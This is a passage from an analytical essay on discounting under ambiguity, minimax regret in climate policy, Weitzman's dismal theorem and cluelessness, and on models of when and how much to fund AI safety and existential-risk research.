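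With smooth ambiguity aversion, the answer depends on the curve φ. If the funder gives the two ends of the range equal tentative probability and φ is the square root, the later unit is worth 0.28, so the funder narrowly prefers 0.3 now. If φ is the logarithm, the later unit is worth 0.08, exactly its value at the average hazard of 0.505 per cent, and a unit in any other year is also worth its value at that hazard. A strong enough dislike of ambiguity can therefore make a funder discount single gains exponentially, at a rate that would be too high for a funder who simply averaged over the hazards.

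A funder that uses robust satisficing must set a target. If the target is 0.25 units, the present benefit meets it at every hazard, while the later benefit meets it only at hazards below about 0.28 per cent. If the target is 0.5 units, the present benefit never meets it, and the later benefit does only at hazards below about 0.14 per cent. A funder with the higher target will therefore choose the later benefit.

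### Gains and losses under maximin

A maximin funder values each outcome under its worst case. For a distant gain, the worst case is the lowest chance that people survive to enjoy it, so the funder would pay at most 0.007 units today for a gain of 1 unit in year 500. For a distant loss, such as a leak from a waste store, the worst case is the highest chance that people survive to suffer it, so the funder would want at least 0.95 units today to accept a loss of 1 unit in the same year. The funder therefore discounts the gain at 1 per cent a year and the loss at 0.01 per cent, and no single rate describes its choices.

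Whether such a funder would prevent a distant harm depends on what it counts. Suppose it can prevent the leak for 0.3 units today. If it counts only the payment and the leak, its worst case is a loss of 0.95 if it does nothing and 0.3 if it pays, so it pays. But if it counts everyone's well-being in year 500, and people living then will have good lives even with the leak, the worst case is early extinction whether or not it pays. Preventing the leak then has a weight of only 0.007, so the funder keeps its money.

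This is a serious weakness in maximin as a guide to preventing catastrophes. A minimax-regret funder would pay in both cases, because regret depends only on the difference between the options.

### Minimax regret and the climate

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, treated the discount rate itself as unknown, because nobody can predict economic growth over centuries and people disagree about how much later generations should count. They used seven possible rates, from 1 to 7 per cent, and left out zero because the calculation has no solution at that rate.

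It combined these rates with six climate models, each reduced to the amount of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon, which ranges from about 1.6 to 2.4°C. For each of the 42 combinations of rate and model, DeCanio and colleagues calculated the emission cuts that would minimise the discounted cost of the cuts and of climate damage. They compared these 42 policies with one another and with making no cuts. The table gives the greatest regret for some of the policies, as a percentage of the present value of future world output, under middling assumptions about costs and damage. All except the last are based on the same climate model.

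| Discount rate behind the policy | Greatest regret |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5 |
| 2% | 0.3 |
| 3% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 2.9 |
| 7% | 5.1 |
| No cuts at all | 44.2 |

The study repeated this for nine combinations of costs and damage. Minimax regret selected a policy based on a 2 per cent rate every time, always with one of the three models that predict the most warming. Peak warming stayed below 2°C in seven of the nine cases, even if the most sensitive climate model was right. In the other two, where cuts were most expensive, it reached 2.2 and 2.7°C.

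The selected rate is low because mistakes are much more costly if the right rate is low. In one of the climate models, making no cuts costs 42 per cent of the present value of future output at a 1 per cent rate, compared with 3.5 per cent under the best policy. At a 5 per cent rate, the figures are 0.79 and 0.51 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on the bottom of the range, and a range starting below 1 per cent would probably have led to a lower rate.

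Iverson (2013), in *Minimax regret discounting*, defends the rule as balanced because it gives equal attention to the mistakes of doing too little and too much. I agree, but someone still has to choose the range. *A quantitative minimax regret approach to climate change* (2010) compares minimax regret with standard cost–benefit analysis at given discount rates. Minimax regret leads to stricter targets at fairly low rates if climate sensitivity and damage are both high, but otherwise makes much less difference. The discount rate can therefore still matter a great deal.

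The 2022 study also does not show that discounting has to be exponential. Apart from making no cuts, every policy it compared was optimal for some constant discount rate, so it could not have selected a policy based on a declining rate.

### Changing course as evidence arrives

DeCanio and colleagues assume the planner chooses a policy once and never revises it. A real funder would keep learning, and rules such as maximin can then make its choices inconsistent over time, even if it handles the evidence correctly.

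*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) gives the example of an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. A maximin chooser thinks the chance of drawing blue is somewhere between 1/6 and 1/2. A bet on "blue or green" has a 2/3 chance of winning, while a bet on "red or green" might have a chance as low as 1/2, so the chooser prefers "blue or green".

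Now somebody draws a ball and announces that it isn't green. The chance that it is red is at least 2/5, but the chance that it is blue could be as low as 1/3, so the chooser now prefers "red or green". If the ball had been green, both bets would have won. The chooser could therefore have known in advance that "red or green" would look at least as good whatever the announcement, yet initially preferred "blue or green". At the start, the unknown proportions didn't affect the chance of winning "blue or green", because fewer blue balls meant more green ones. After the announcement, that bet can win only if the ball is blue, so its chance of winning depends on the unknown proportions.

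Epstein and Schneider show that a maximin chooser avoids such reversals if the set of probability distributions is "rectangular" and the chooser updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if every view it allows about the next step can go with every view it allows about what follows. The value of a plan can then be worked out backwards, one step at a time:

Vₜ = u(cₜ) + β × min E[Vₜ₊₁]

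Here u(cₜ) is the benefit in year t, β is the discount factor, and the minimum is over the possible probabilities for the next step.

A hazard that is unknown but the same every year fails this condition, because a funder who assumes 1 per cent for this year must assume it for next year too. The condition holds if the hazard can be anywhere in the range each year, whatever it was before. The worst case for a gain in year 500 is then 1 per cent in every year, so a consistent maximin funder discounts distant gains exponentially at 1 per cent. But the funder still discounts distant losses at 0.01 per cent.

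This kind of consistency has drawbacks. With the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, the urn chooser prefers "red or green" from the start, although "blue or green" has a known chance of 2/3. Epstein and Schneider accept that time consistency is doubtful in such cases, but they find it natural when people think about uncertainty one step at a time. A funder with a fixed yearly range also learns nothing from survival. After a thousand safe years it would still treat a yearly risk of 1 per cent as possible, although at that rate humanity would have had only a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting that long. Epstein and Schneider's model lets the funder narrow the range in response to past events.

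Smooth ambiguity aversion faces similar limits. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, derive a condition for it similar to rectangularity. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that under standard assumptions, anyone who values plans step by step must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which means the aversion can't fade when every possible outcome improves by the same amount. It does fade with the square-root and logarithmic curves above, so a funder who used the logarithm to justify exponential discounting would have trouble meeting those assumptions.

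### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman thought that ordinary expected utility, without any special aversion to ambiguity, was enough to make unknown dangers extremely important. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he calculates the discount weight of an extra unit of consumption that people are guaranteed to receive about two centuries from now.

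Let consumption be 1 now and exp(Y) later, where Y is growth after climate damage. With δ and η as in the Ramsey rule, but δ covering the whole period, the weight is the expected value of exp(−δ − ηY). If Y has a normal distribution with mean g and a known standard deviation s, this is

exp(−δ − ηg + ½η²s²)

The last term raises the weight because an extra unit does most good if people turn out to be poor.

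Now suppose that people don't know s and have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. The distribution of Y then has fat tails, so the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. The value of an extra unit rises exponentially as Y falls, so it eventually rises faster than the probability falls. Its expected value is therefore infinite for any δ and any finite amount of data.

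Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

Here λ measures how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of ruin. If λ is 100, someone would want 1 per cent more consumption in return for accepting a one in 10,000 chance of death. With η at 2, the minimum is then about 1 per cent of present consumption. If λ is 1,000, as it might be for the loss of civilisation, the minimum falls to about 0.1 per cent. The "dismal theorem" is that the discount weight grows without limit as λ grows. If there is no known limit to the damage, the value people put on avoiding ruin can therefore matter more than the rate of pure time preference.

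Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem assumes an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. On that assumption, society should be willing to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid, however unlikely it was to hit. Weitzman's minimum level of consumption removes this absurdity. But Weitzman had already replied that the problem remains, because the infinite value is replaced by a very large finite one that depends on a minimum nobody knows how to set.

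Nordhaus also criticised Weitzman's climate estimates. Weitzman had put the chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming at about 5 per cent, and of more than 20°C at about 1 per cent, partly by averaging the upper limits of 22 studies. Nordhaus pointed out that combining independent studies should narrow the uncertainty. In his example, averaging the upper limits from a sample of 10 and a sample of 10,000 gives a figure about 18 times too high. He also used Antarctic ice cores to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could cause at most about 12°C of warming. These are good objections to Weitzman's numbers. But nobody knows what 12°C would do to civilisation, so a limit on warming doesn't set a limit on damage, as Weitzman had already noted.

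To estimate how fat the tail is, Nordhaus looked at output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It fell by more than half in 1.1 per cent of the ten-year periods. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its starting level is proportional to c^a, a smaller a means a fatter tail. Nordhaus took a to be about 3 and concluded that the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which he thought too high.

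That threshold seems to be one too high, because his formula uses the exponent of the probability density, which is a − 1, but he put in a. The expected value of an extra unit is infinite once η reaches a, so the threshold is 3. His estimates of a ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, and the lowest is close to the η of 2 that Weitzman used. In any case, slumps from which countries recovered are weak evidence about the collapse of civilisation.

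Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they may make no difference to what anyone should do. Nordhaus suggests repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer disasters included, to see whether the best policy stops changing.

The theorem also concerns an extra unit that reaches people however bad things get. A store of seeds might still reach people after a collapse, and could deserve a weight far above 1. But after extinction an extra unit reaches nobody, so the theorem can't show how much to spend on preventing extinction.

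### Cluelessness

Weitzman's funder at least knows that the extra unit would help. Greaves's work on cluelessness considers people who can't tell whether the distant effects of an act will be good or bad on balance. Helping someone across a road slightly delays the traffic, which changes when some couples conceive and therefore who is born in every later generation. In cases like this, which Greaves calls simple cluelessness, there is no more reason to expect the distant effects to be good than bad, so they cancel out in expectation.

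Hilary Greaves thinks complex cluelessness is more troubling than simple cluelessness. Giving out bed nets saves children from malaria, but it may also change the size of the population for generations. There are serious reasons to think that change would be good and serious reasons to think it would be bad. We have no obvious way to weigh these reasons, and assuming that they cancel out would be arbitrary.

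Simple cluelessness doesn't justify discounting. Effects that are equally likely to be good or bad cancel out whether they occur next year or in 500 years, even if the funder gives both dates full weight.

Ignorance that grows with time is a better reason to discount far-future effects. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, a funder expects a project's effect in any given year to be zero on average. It then makes a forecast whose error variance grows in proportion to the number of years ahead. If the effect and the error are both normally distributed, the funder should multiply its forecast by 1/(1 + kt), where t is the number of years ahead and k measures how quickly forecasts get worse. If k is 0.02, it should keep 83 per cent of a forecast effect in year 10 and 9 per cent in year 500. The multiplier falls hyperbolically rather than exponentially. It adjusts for the forecast's unreliability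 and doesn't reduce the value placed on future people, so a reliable forecast for year 500 would need little or no reduction. This method also requires probabilities, which the funder lacks in cases of complex cluelessness.

One response to complex cluelessness is to keep a set of probabilities and rank two options only if every member of the set agrees. If the set covers hazards from 0.01 to 1 per cent, 1 unit in year 500 is better than a present benefit below 0.007, worse than one above 0.95, and unranked against anything in between. For a unit in year 10, the unranked range runs only from 0.90 to 0.999. The range is widest at about year 465 and then slowly narrows, because even a hazard of 0.01 per cent eventually reduces the weight given to the future benefit. The original choice between 0.3 units now and 1 unit in year 500 falls well inside the unranked range.

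Unranked options aren't equally good. If they were, raising the present benefit from 0.3 to 0.31 would make it the better choice. Here the options remain unranked after the increase, because some hazards in the range still favour the later unit. A funder with a single discount rate would have one break-even point, and any present benefit above it would be the better choice.

The funder still has to spend its money on something. It might choose the present benefit because it can check the results, or the later one because few other funders are working on it. If it chose the present benefit, it would be acting as if it discounted benefits in year 500 at more than 0.24 per cent a year. But it would not have to adopt that rate just because it does not know the probabilities, and it could choose the later benefit without making a mistake.

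## Models of when to fund safety research

A funder that can't tell which of two projects is better may be able to tell in ten years. It can keep its money until then, but the catastrophe may come first. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, and since 2014 researchers have applied similar reasoning to existential risk, mostly from artificial intelligence. A funder with no pure time preference can have equally good reasons to spend early or to wait.

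### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a developer can build on now or later but can never restore afterwards. If people will learn more about the consequences in the meantime, waiting has an extra benefit, because they can still decide against building. Economists often call this version of option value quasi-option value. The OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more.

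Henry (1974) reached a similar result the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is not risk-averse.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) set out the reasoning in *Quasi-Option Value* with a two-period model. Suppose building now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second, the development turns out to be worth either 100 or −60, with equal probability.

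| Choice | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Build now | 10 + 50 − 30 = 30 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Wait, learn the outcome, and build only if it is good | 50 |

Building now is worth 30. A planner who ignores the chance to learn values waiting at 20, so they will build now. A planner who expects to learn values waiting at 50, so they will wait. The option value is the difference between these two values of waiting, 50 − 20 = 30.

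Option value is never negative, but it doesn't always justify waiting. If building now brought 40 in the first period instead of 10, it would be worth 60 in total, more than waiting, although the option value would still be 30. Fisher and Hanemann wrote partly to correct the economist A. M. Freeman, who had confused the option value with the overall advantage of waiting.

The result holds in fewer cases when people choose how much to build rather than whether to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it still holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

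Safety research differs from the ring road because waiting to fund it, like funding it, can be irreversible. A grant to the wrong approach uses up the money, and a catastrophe during the wait would prevent any later grants.

### Choosing between two research approaches

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two research approaches. Exactly one would prevent a catastrophe, and each is equally likely to be the right one. If the funder picks one now, the chance of success is 1/2.

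If it waits, the catastrophe comes first with probability q. Otherwise, the funder learns which approach works with probability L and must guess with probability 1 − L. Its chance of success is therefore

(1 − q) × [L + (1 − L)/2] = (1 − q)(1 + L)/2

Waiting is better only if this is more than 1/2, which requires (1 − q)(1 + L) > 1. If L is 0.5, q must be below one third. The last column of the table gives the constant yearly hazard that would produce the break-even q over a ten-year wait.

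| Chance of learning, L | Waiting wins if q is below | Yearly hazard over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.9% |

The factor 1 − q is the chance that the money can still be useful. It resembles a discount factor, but the calculation includes no pure time preference.

Investment returns, like information, can justify waiting. Suppose the funder expects to learn nothing, but its money will eventually double and pay for both approaches. It will then succeed for certain if the catastrophe hasn't happened yet, so waiting is better if the chance of surviving until then is above one half. The money doubles before the chance of survival halves only if the rate of return is higher than the hazard rate.

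The discussion so far has assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which people find out about a project only by starting it. For example, an oil company may have to drill a well to discover whether a site contains oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for acting now.

Safety research often produces the information that a patient funder is waiting for. Suppose that only a pilot study can reveal the right approach, and that it does so with probability 0.5. The pilot uses a tenth of the budget, which lowers the later chance of success by a tenth. If q is 0.1, the funder has a 61 per cent chance of success with the pilot, compared with 50 per cent for backing one approach fully now and 45 per cent for waiting without a pilot. The best of these three options is therefore to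 spend a tenth of the budget on the pilot now and keep the rest for later.

How much safety research to fund depends on how much it takes to learn something. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about development. If a small amount of development reveals everything, a small amount may be enough, but a larger amount may be best if the information comes more gradually. They also think that separate research can resolve most uncertainty about environmental damage without any building. A funder of safety research can't separate the two in this way, because the project is the research.

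Other funders can use the results too. If the first funder fully backs one approach, the result is public, and another funder can still pay for the other approach, the overall chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 95 per cent. A funder that considers only its own budget will therefore undervalue early research.

### Which kinds of work should come first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord (2014) asked when an hour of work does the most good. He named five effects, one of which favours waiting:

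- **Nearsightedness:** people see distant dangers less clearly, so early work may address the wrong risk or use the wrong method, or other people would have done it anyway.
- **Course setting:** a change of direction does more good the earlier it happens.
- **Self-improvement:** people and organisations have longer to use skills they gain early.
- **Growth:** early work can bring in money and people, who may bring in more.
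- **Serial depth:** some research has stages that must follow one another, and extra staff can't make up for lost time.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that an hour spent on growth or better direction could be worth ten times as much. He concluded that people should concentrate on growth and better direction over the next decade and do more research on specific risks afterwards.

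These were judgments rather than estimates, and they depend heavily on when the danger arrives. Ord also suggested that an hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. Over 25 years, a hundredfold increase requires growth of about 20 per cent a year. If the danger came after five years, the same growth rate would produce only about two and a half hours.

Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. He therefore expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. That forecast is now out of date, and the decade for which he recommended the general tasks has passed. By his own reasoning, the case for direct research is stronger than it was in 2014.

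Ord accepted that some early research was needed to find out whether a risk was credible and to attract academics. One reader went further and argued that doing research attracts people who want to do it, while discussing future research attracts those who like to talk. The reader also thought that people learn things from trying to solve a problem that they can't learn from planning. Both points treat learning as dependent on doing the research, as in the pilot study.

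### Risks that may come early

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do direct work soon. Only people working now can prepare for dangers that arrive early, whereas many others will have a chance to work on those that arrive late.

His first model compares two problems. The early problem is making AI safe if it reaches roughly human level within 20 years, and the late problem is making it safe if it takes 20 to 70 years. The value of an extra unit of work on either is

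v = p × n/r

Here p is the probability of facing that problem, n is how relevant today's work will be when the solution is needed, and r is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline.

Dividing by r assumes that a problem's difficulty is very uncertain. If the problem might need anywhere from ten researcher-years to ten thousand, each doubling of the work adds about the same chance of solving it. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra year is worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 years of work as on one that will receive 1,000.

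Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, gave Cotton-Barratt their estimates of the ratios.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, late to early | 3 | 1 to 10 |

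Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable, although that problem was much less likely to arise.

In his first model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much other people do later. In his second, he assumes that if a funder raises the total work done so far by 1 per cent, the total stays 1 per cent higher for ever. The value of the boost then depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on the deadline. The medians give a ratio of 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late problem is about one and a half times as valuable.

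Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and drew only the weak conclusion that funders should pay more attention to early scenarios. That caution was right, because the ratio in the first model ranges from about 0.12 when the lowest estimates are combined to 153 when the highest are. The estimates are also from 2015, when the early period ran to 2035.

He also noted that a funder who is unsure of r, the total researcher-years a problem will receive, should use the average of 1/r, not 1 divided by the average of r. If the late problem is equally likely to receive 100 or 10,000 researcher-years, the average total is 5,050. But an extra year is worth as much as it would be if the total were certain to be about 198, because most of its value comes from the case in which few others work on the problem. Funders who use the average total will underfund the late problem.

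In the discussion of Ord's essay, one commenter objected that someone who solves the easy problems early merely leaves harder ones for others. The objection is right about the order of work on a single problem, but it doesn't refute Cotton-Barratt's comparison, because an early deadline leaves everyone less time to work, whoever does the easy part.

### Patient funders and impatient ones

The economist Philip Trammell has examined how long philanthropists should invest before they give. In the simplest version of this problem, there is a single funder, returns are constant and the benefit of spending is logarithmic. Each year, the funder should spend a fraction of its capital equal to its discount rate, whatever the return on investment.

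Suppose two funders each have £1 billion and earn 5 per cent a year. The first discounts the future at 2 per cent a year and spends £20 million in the first year. The second discounts at 0.1 per cent, only to allow for extinction, and spends £1 million. The second fund grows faster, but its yearly spending doesn't overtake the first's for about 158 years.

The result is sensitive to how quickly the benefits of spending diminish. With η from the Ramsey rule and a return of r, the best yearly fraction is

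r − (r − discount rate)/η

If η is 2 instead of 1, the patient funder should spend 2.55 per cent of its capital a year instead of 0.1 per cent. It should also spend faster if the money might disappear. With logarithmic benefits, a 2 per cent yearly chance that the fund collapses or that its trustees abandon its purpose justifies spending about 2 per cent a year, even with no extinction risk and no pure time preference.

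Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, notes that a philanthropist who isn't the only funder must also consider how others will respond. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that differences in patience lead funders to spend at different times. In the simplest settings, patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing late.

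In an example with two periods and no interest, two funders each have £100 million and want to support the same programme. The impatient funder wants 80 per cent of the total spent in the first period, while the patient funder wants an equal split. If the impatient funder spends all its money in the first period, the patient funder should spend all its money in the second, which produces the equal split it wants. The impatient funder would still prefer more spending in the first period but has no money left to move there.

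The patient funder cares equally about both periods but spends nothing in the first, so its spending is again poor evidence of its values. Trammell also finds that impatient funders have a first-mover advantage, since they can spend early and leave patient funders to pay for the later years.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people now. The recipients could invest the money themselves at 7 per cent a year, which would turn it into about $8.7 trillion after a century. If they would rather spend it, a donor who invests it for them instead of giving it to them now needs a reason to overrule them. This is a good objection to delaying cash gifts to people alive today, but it is weaker for safety research, where many of the people who would benefit don't exist yet and can't choose between spending and saving.

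*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which supports waiting, concedes that there is no simple model or finding on how the cost of reducing risk will change. Without one, a fund could keep growing while the opportunities it was meant for disappear, or it could postpone spending endlessly, as described in *The Philanthropist's Paradox*.

### Saving for a danger that may have a date

A funder who wants to reduce extinction risk can start with a simple comparison. Suppose the hazard is h a year, and a small sum would permanently cut it by a fraction f. The expected future is 1/h years, so spending the sum now adds about f/h years. If the funder invests at a return of r and waits t years, the sum can make a larger cut, but people may not survive to benefit. The expected gain is

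(f/h) × exp((r − h)t)

Waiting is better if the annual return, r, is greater than the annual hazard, h. With a return of 2 per cent and a hazard of 0.2 per cent, waiting 50 years makes the money about two and a half times as effective.

This assumes that a given cut in risk always costs the same. If other funders pay for the cheapest projects first and the cost rises by c a year, waiting is better only if r exceeds h + c. A rise of 3 per cent a year would reverse the answer in the example. A constant hazard also describes AI risk poorly, because people expect that risk to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems.

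Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, modelled the second problem in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*. In his model, all donors to AI safety act together and don't know when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities, will arrive. If they spend more now, they are more likely to finish the necessary research before an early arrival. If they invest, they can pay for more research in total and will have more left for other good causes afterwards.

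In Dickens's model, donors should spend nothing on research while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade. They should spend about 3 per cent of their capital a year from a few decades before the median date forecast for AGI, and less if that date passes without it. The forum page *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* puts the best rate at no more than 5 per cent a year, even with an aggressive forecast. Dickens warned that the model was wrong and that only its broad direction might be useful.

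In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a tool that calculates the spending schedule most likely to make the arrival of AGI go well. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent, when the actual rate was at most 3 per cent. In most cases, the best schedule did 5 to 15 per cent better than spending only the interest.

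At a return of 5 per cent, a fund that spends 5 per cent a year stays roughly the same size, while one that spends 35 per cent a year loses about 85 per cent of its capital in five years. The two models therefore agree only at 5 per cent. They may differ partly because money left over after a safe arrival is still valuable in Dickens's model, which makes saving more attractive.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer contrast their result with earlier models in which low discount rates favoured waiting to spend. They describe those models as including constant interest rates, diminishing returns and a low discount rate for existential risk. Adding a date after which safety research may be useless changes the conclusion, even if funders care just as much about later generations.

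The model also uses a discount rate of 2 per cent for existential risks other than AI, which implies only a 55 per cent chance of escaping those risks for 30 years. One reader in the discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the rate far too high. The same reader was surprised that the greatest effort always came after the most likely year for AGI, and wondered whether this discredited the model.

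Extra research effort can be more useful after the most likely year of arrival than during it, for example if the research community grows by 10 per cent a year while the chance of arrival falls by 3 per cent a year. The most likely year can have a probability of only a few per cent, with much of the remaining probability spread over later years. But a funder who isn't confident that the research community will grow this fast has less reason to wait.

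Both sets of figures date from before 2025 and are based on the forecasts and funds available at the time, so they don't show what funders should spend in 2026.

### How much to spend against a near danger

The models of Dickens and of Cook and Corlouer spread a philanthropic fund's spending over time. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) instead asks how much of its income a whole society should spend. Jones begins with people's concern for their own lives. US agencies typically value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than the yearly output per person of about $85,000.

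In his model, people choose how much to spend on reducing a one-off extinction risk at the end of a period. They should spend until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would through consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition is

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 per cent rise in spending, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with low values for effectiveness (0.01), risk (1 per cent) and the value of life (180), which multiply to give 1.8 per cent.

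His full model allows the risk and the effectiveness of spending to change as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent and comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one year's entire output would remove a quarter of it. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the best yearly spending when one assumption changes at a time.

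| Assumption | Share of output |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

If the danger is further off, the share of output spent each year is lower but the total is higher. Spending adds up to about 85 per cent of one year's output over 5 years, and about 204 per cent over 20 years. People who expect the danger later should therefore spread a larger effort over more years rather than postpone it.

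The discount rate has only a modest effect because the danger is near. Jones discounts at 1 per cent a year. Raising the discount rate on the ten-year wait to 5 per cent, with the rest of his equations unchanged, lowers the best share from 15.8 to about 11 per cent. A funder who cared only about people already alive would still have a strong reason to spend.

Concern for future generations matters more for small risks. If the baseline risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, selfish people should spend nothing. Counting a future generation raises the best share to spend from zero to about 5 per cent. Jones assumes that this generation is as large as the present population, and he values each of its lives at twice as much as the remaining life of an average American today.

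For the 1 per cent risk, including more future people raises spending by less and less. In the same equations, the share spent is about 49 per cent if the future population is ten times the present one, and about 68 per cent if it is a hundred times. The increases shrink because, as spending rises, less removable risk remains and people find it harder to give up more consumption.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. With future generations excluded, the average share was 8.1 per cent, but spending nothing was best in 33 per cent of the simulations. With one future generation included, the average rose to 18.4 per cent, and spending nothing was best in 15 per cent. Spending nothing was best when the risk was low and the available methods were ineffective.

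The simulations cover a wide range of assumptions, but Jones chose them, and nobody has measured how much a given sum reduces extinction risk. He compares the figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He accepts that the comparison is limited and that the pandemic response may have been too large or too small. Jones makes a good case that a near-term extinction risk can justify large spending on selfish grounds, but his exact percentages are not very reliable.

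### Dividing a budget between quick and slow projects

A funder who doesn't know when AI will become dangerous can divide its money between projects suited to different dates. Suppose it has £100 million and can pay for quick projects, which help only if the danger comes early, or slow ones, which help only if it comes late. Let P be the probability that the danger comes early. With logarithmic returns, the best shares are proportional to the probabilities, as they are when money is divided among periods, so the funder should spend £100P million on quick projects. If P is 20 per cent, that means £20 million on quick projects and £80 million on slow ones. The best split stays the same even if every pound spent on slow projects does four times as much work, because with logarithmic returns this raises the chance of success by the same amount however the budget is split.

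The best split does depend on what other funders will spend. If they will add £300 million for the late problem, but not in time to help with an early danger, the combined £400 million should be split in the same proportion. The funder should therefore spend £400P million on quick projects, up to its whole budget of £100 million.

| Chance of an early danger | Quick projects, if nobody else helps | Quick projects, if others will add £300 million later |
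| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | £5 million | £20 million |
| 20% | £20 million | £80 million |
| 50% | £50 million | £100 million |

This applies Cotton-Barratt's argument to a whole budget. The researchers he consulted in 2015 put the odds of early to late arrival at 0.22, or an 18 per cent chance of early arrival if one of the two must happen. They could have thought a late danger much more likely and still favoured spending most of their money on the early one.

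Current forecasts differ in both what they measure and what they predict. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gives a median chance of 80 per cent. The report uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

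Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, or grows six- to eightfold a year. If the trend continues, it suggests that AI meeting the panel's definition will arrive much earlier than 2050, although AI could complete long tasks without outperforming experts in every occupation. AI might also become dangerous before it meets that definition, and the panel's median would then be too late a deadline for safety research.

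Suppose the quick projects would be ready before 2050 and the slow ones only afterwards. If AGI never arrives, neither kind is useful, so the funder can ignore that case. On the expert median, half the remaining probability falls before 2050, so £50 million should go to quick projects. A funder who infers from the faster trend that AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving before 2050 should spend £90 million on them. One who gives the two views equal weight should spend £70 million.

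If other funders will add £300 million later, the answer is £100 million in all three cases, so the disagreement about dates no longer affects the decision. But to divide money between a project that will be ready in 2030 and one that will take until 2045, the funder needs probabilities for the years in between, not just a median date.

Real projects don't divide so neatly. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, one example of work that is most valuable if AI arrives soon is making detailed plans for using existing safety techniques. Building a strong AI safety community in China is more valuable if there is more time. Work aimed at an early arrival can also train people who will be useful later, which is a reason to spend more on quick projects than the formula suggests. But some slow projects must start now, so a funder can't always put them off until it knows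 there is time.

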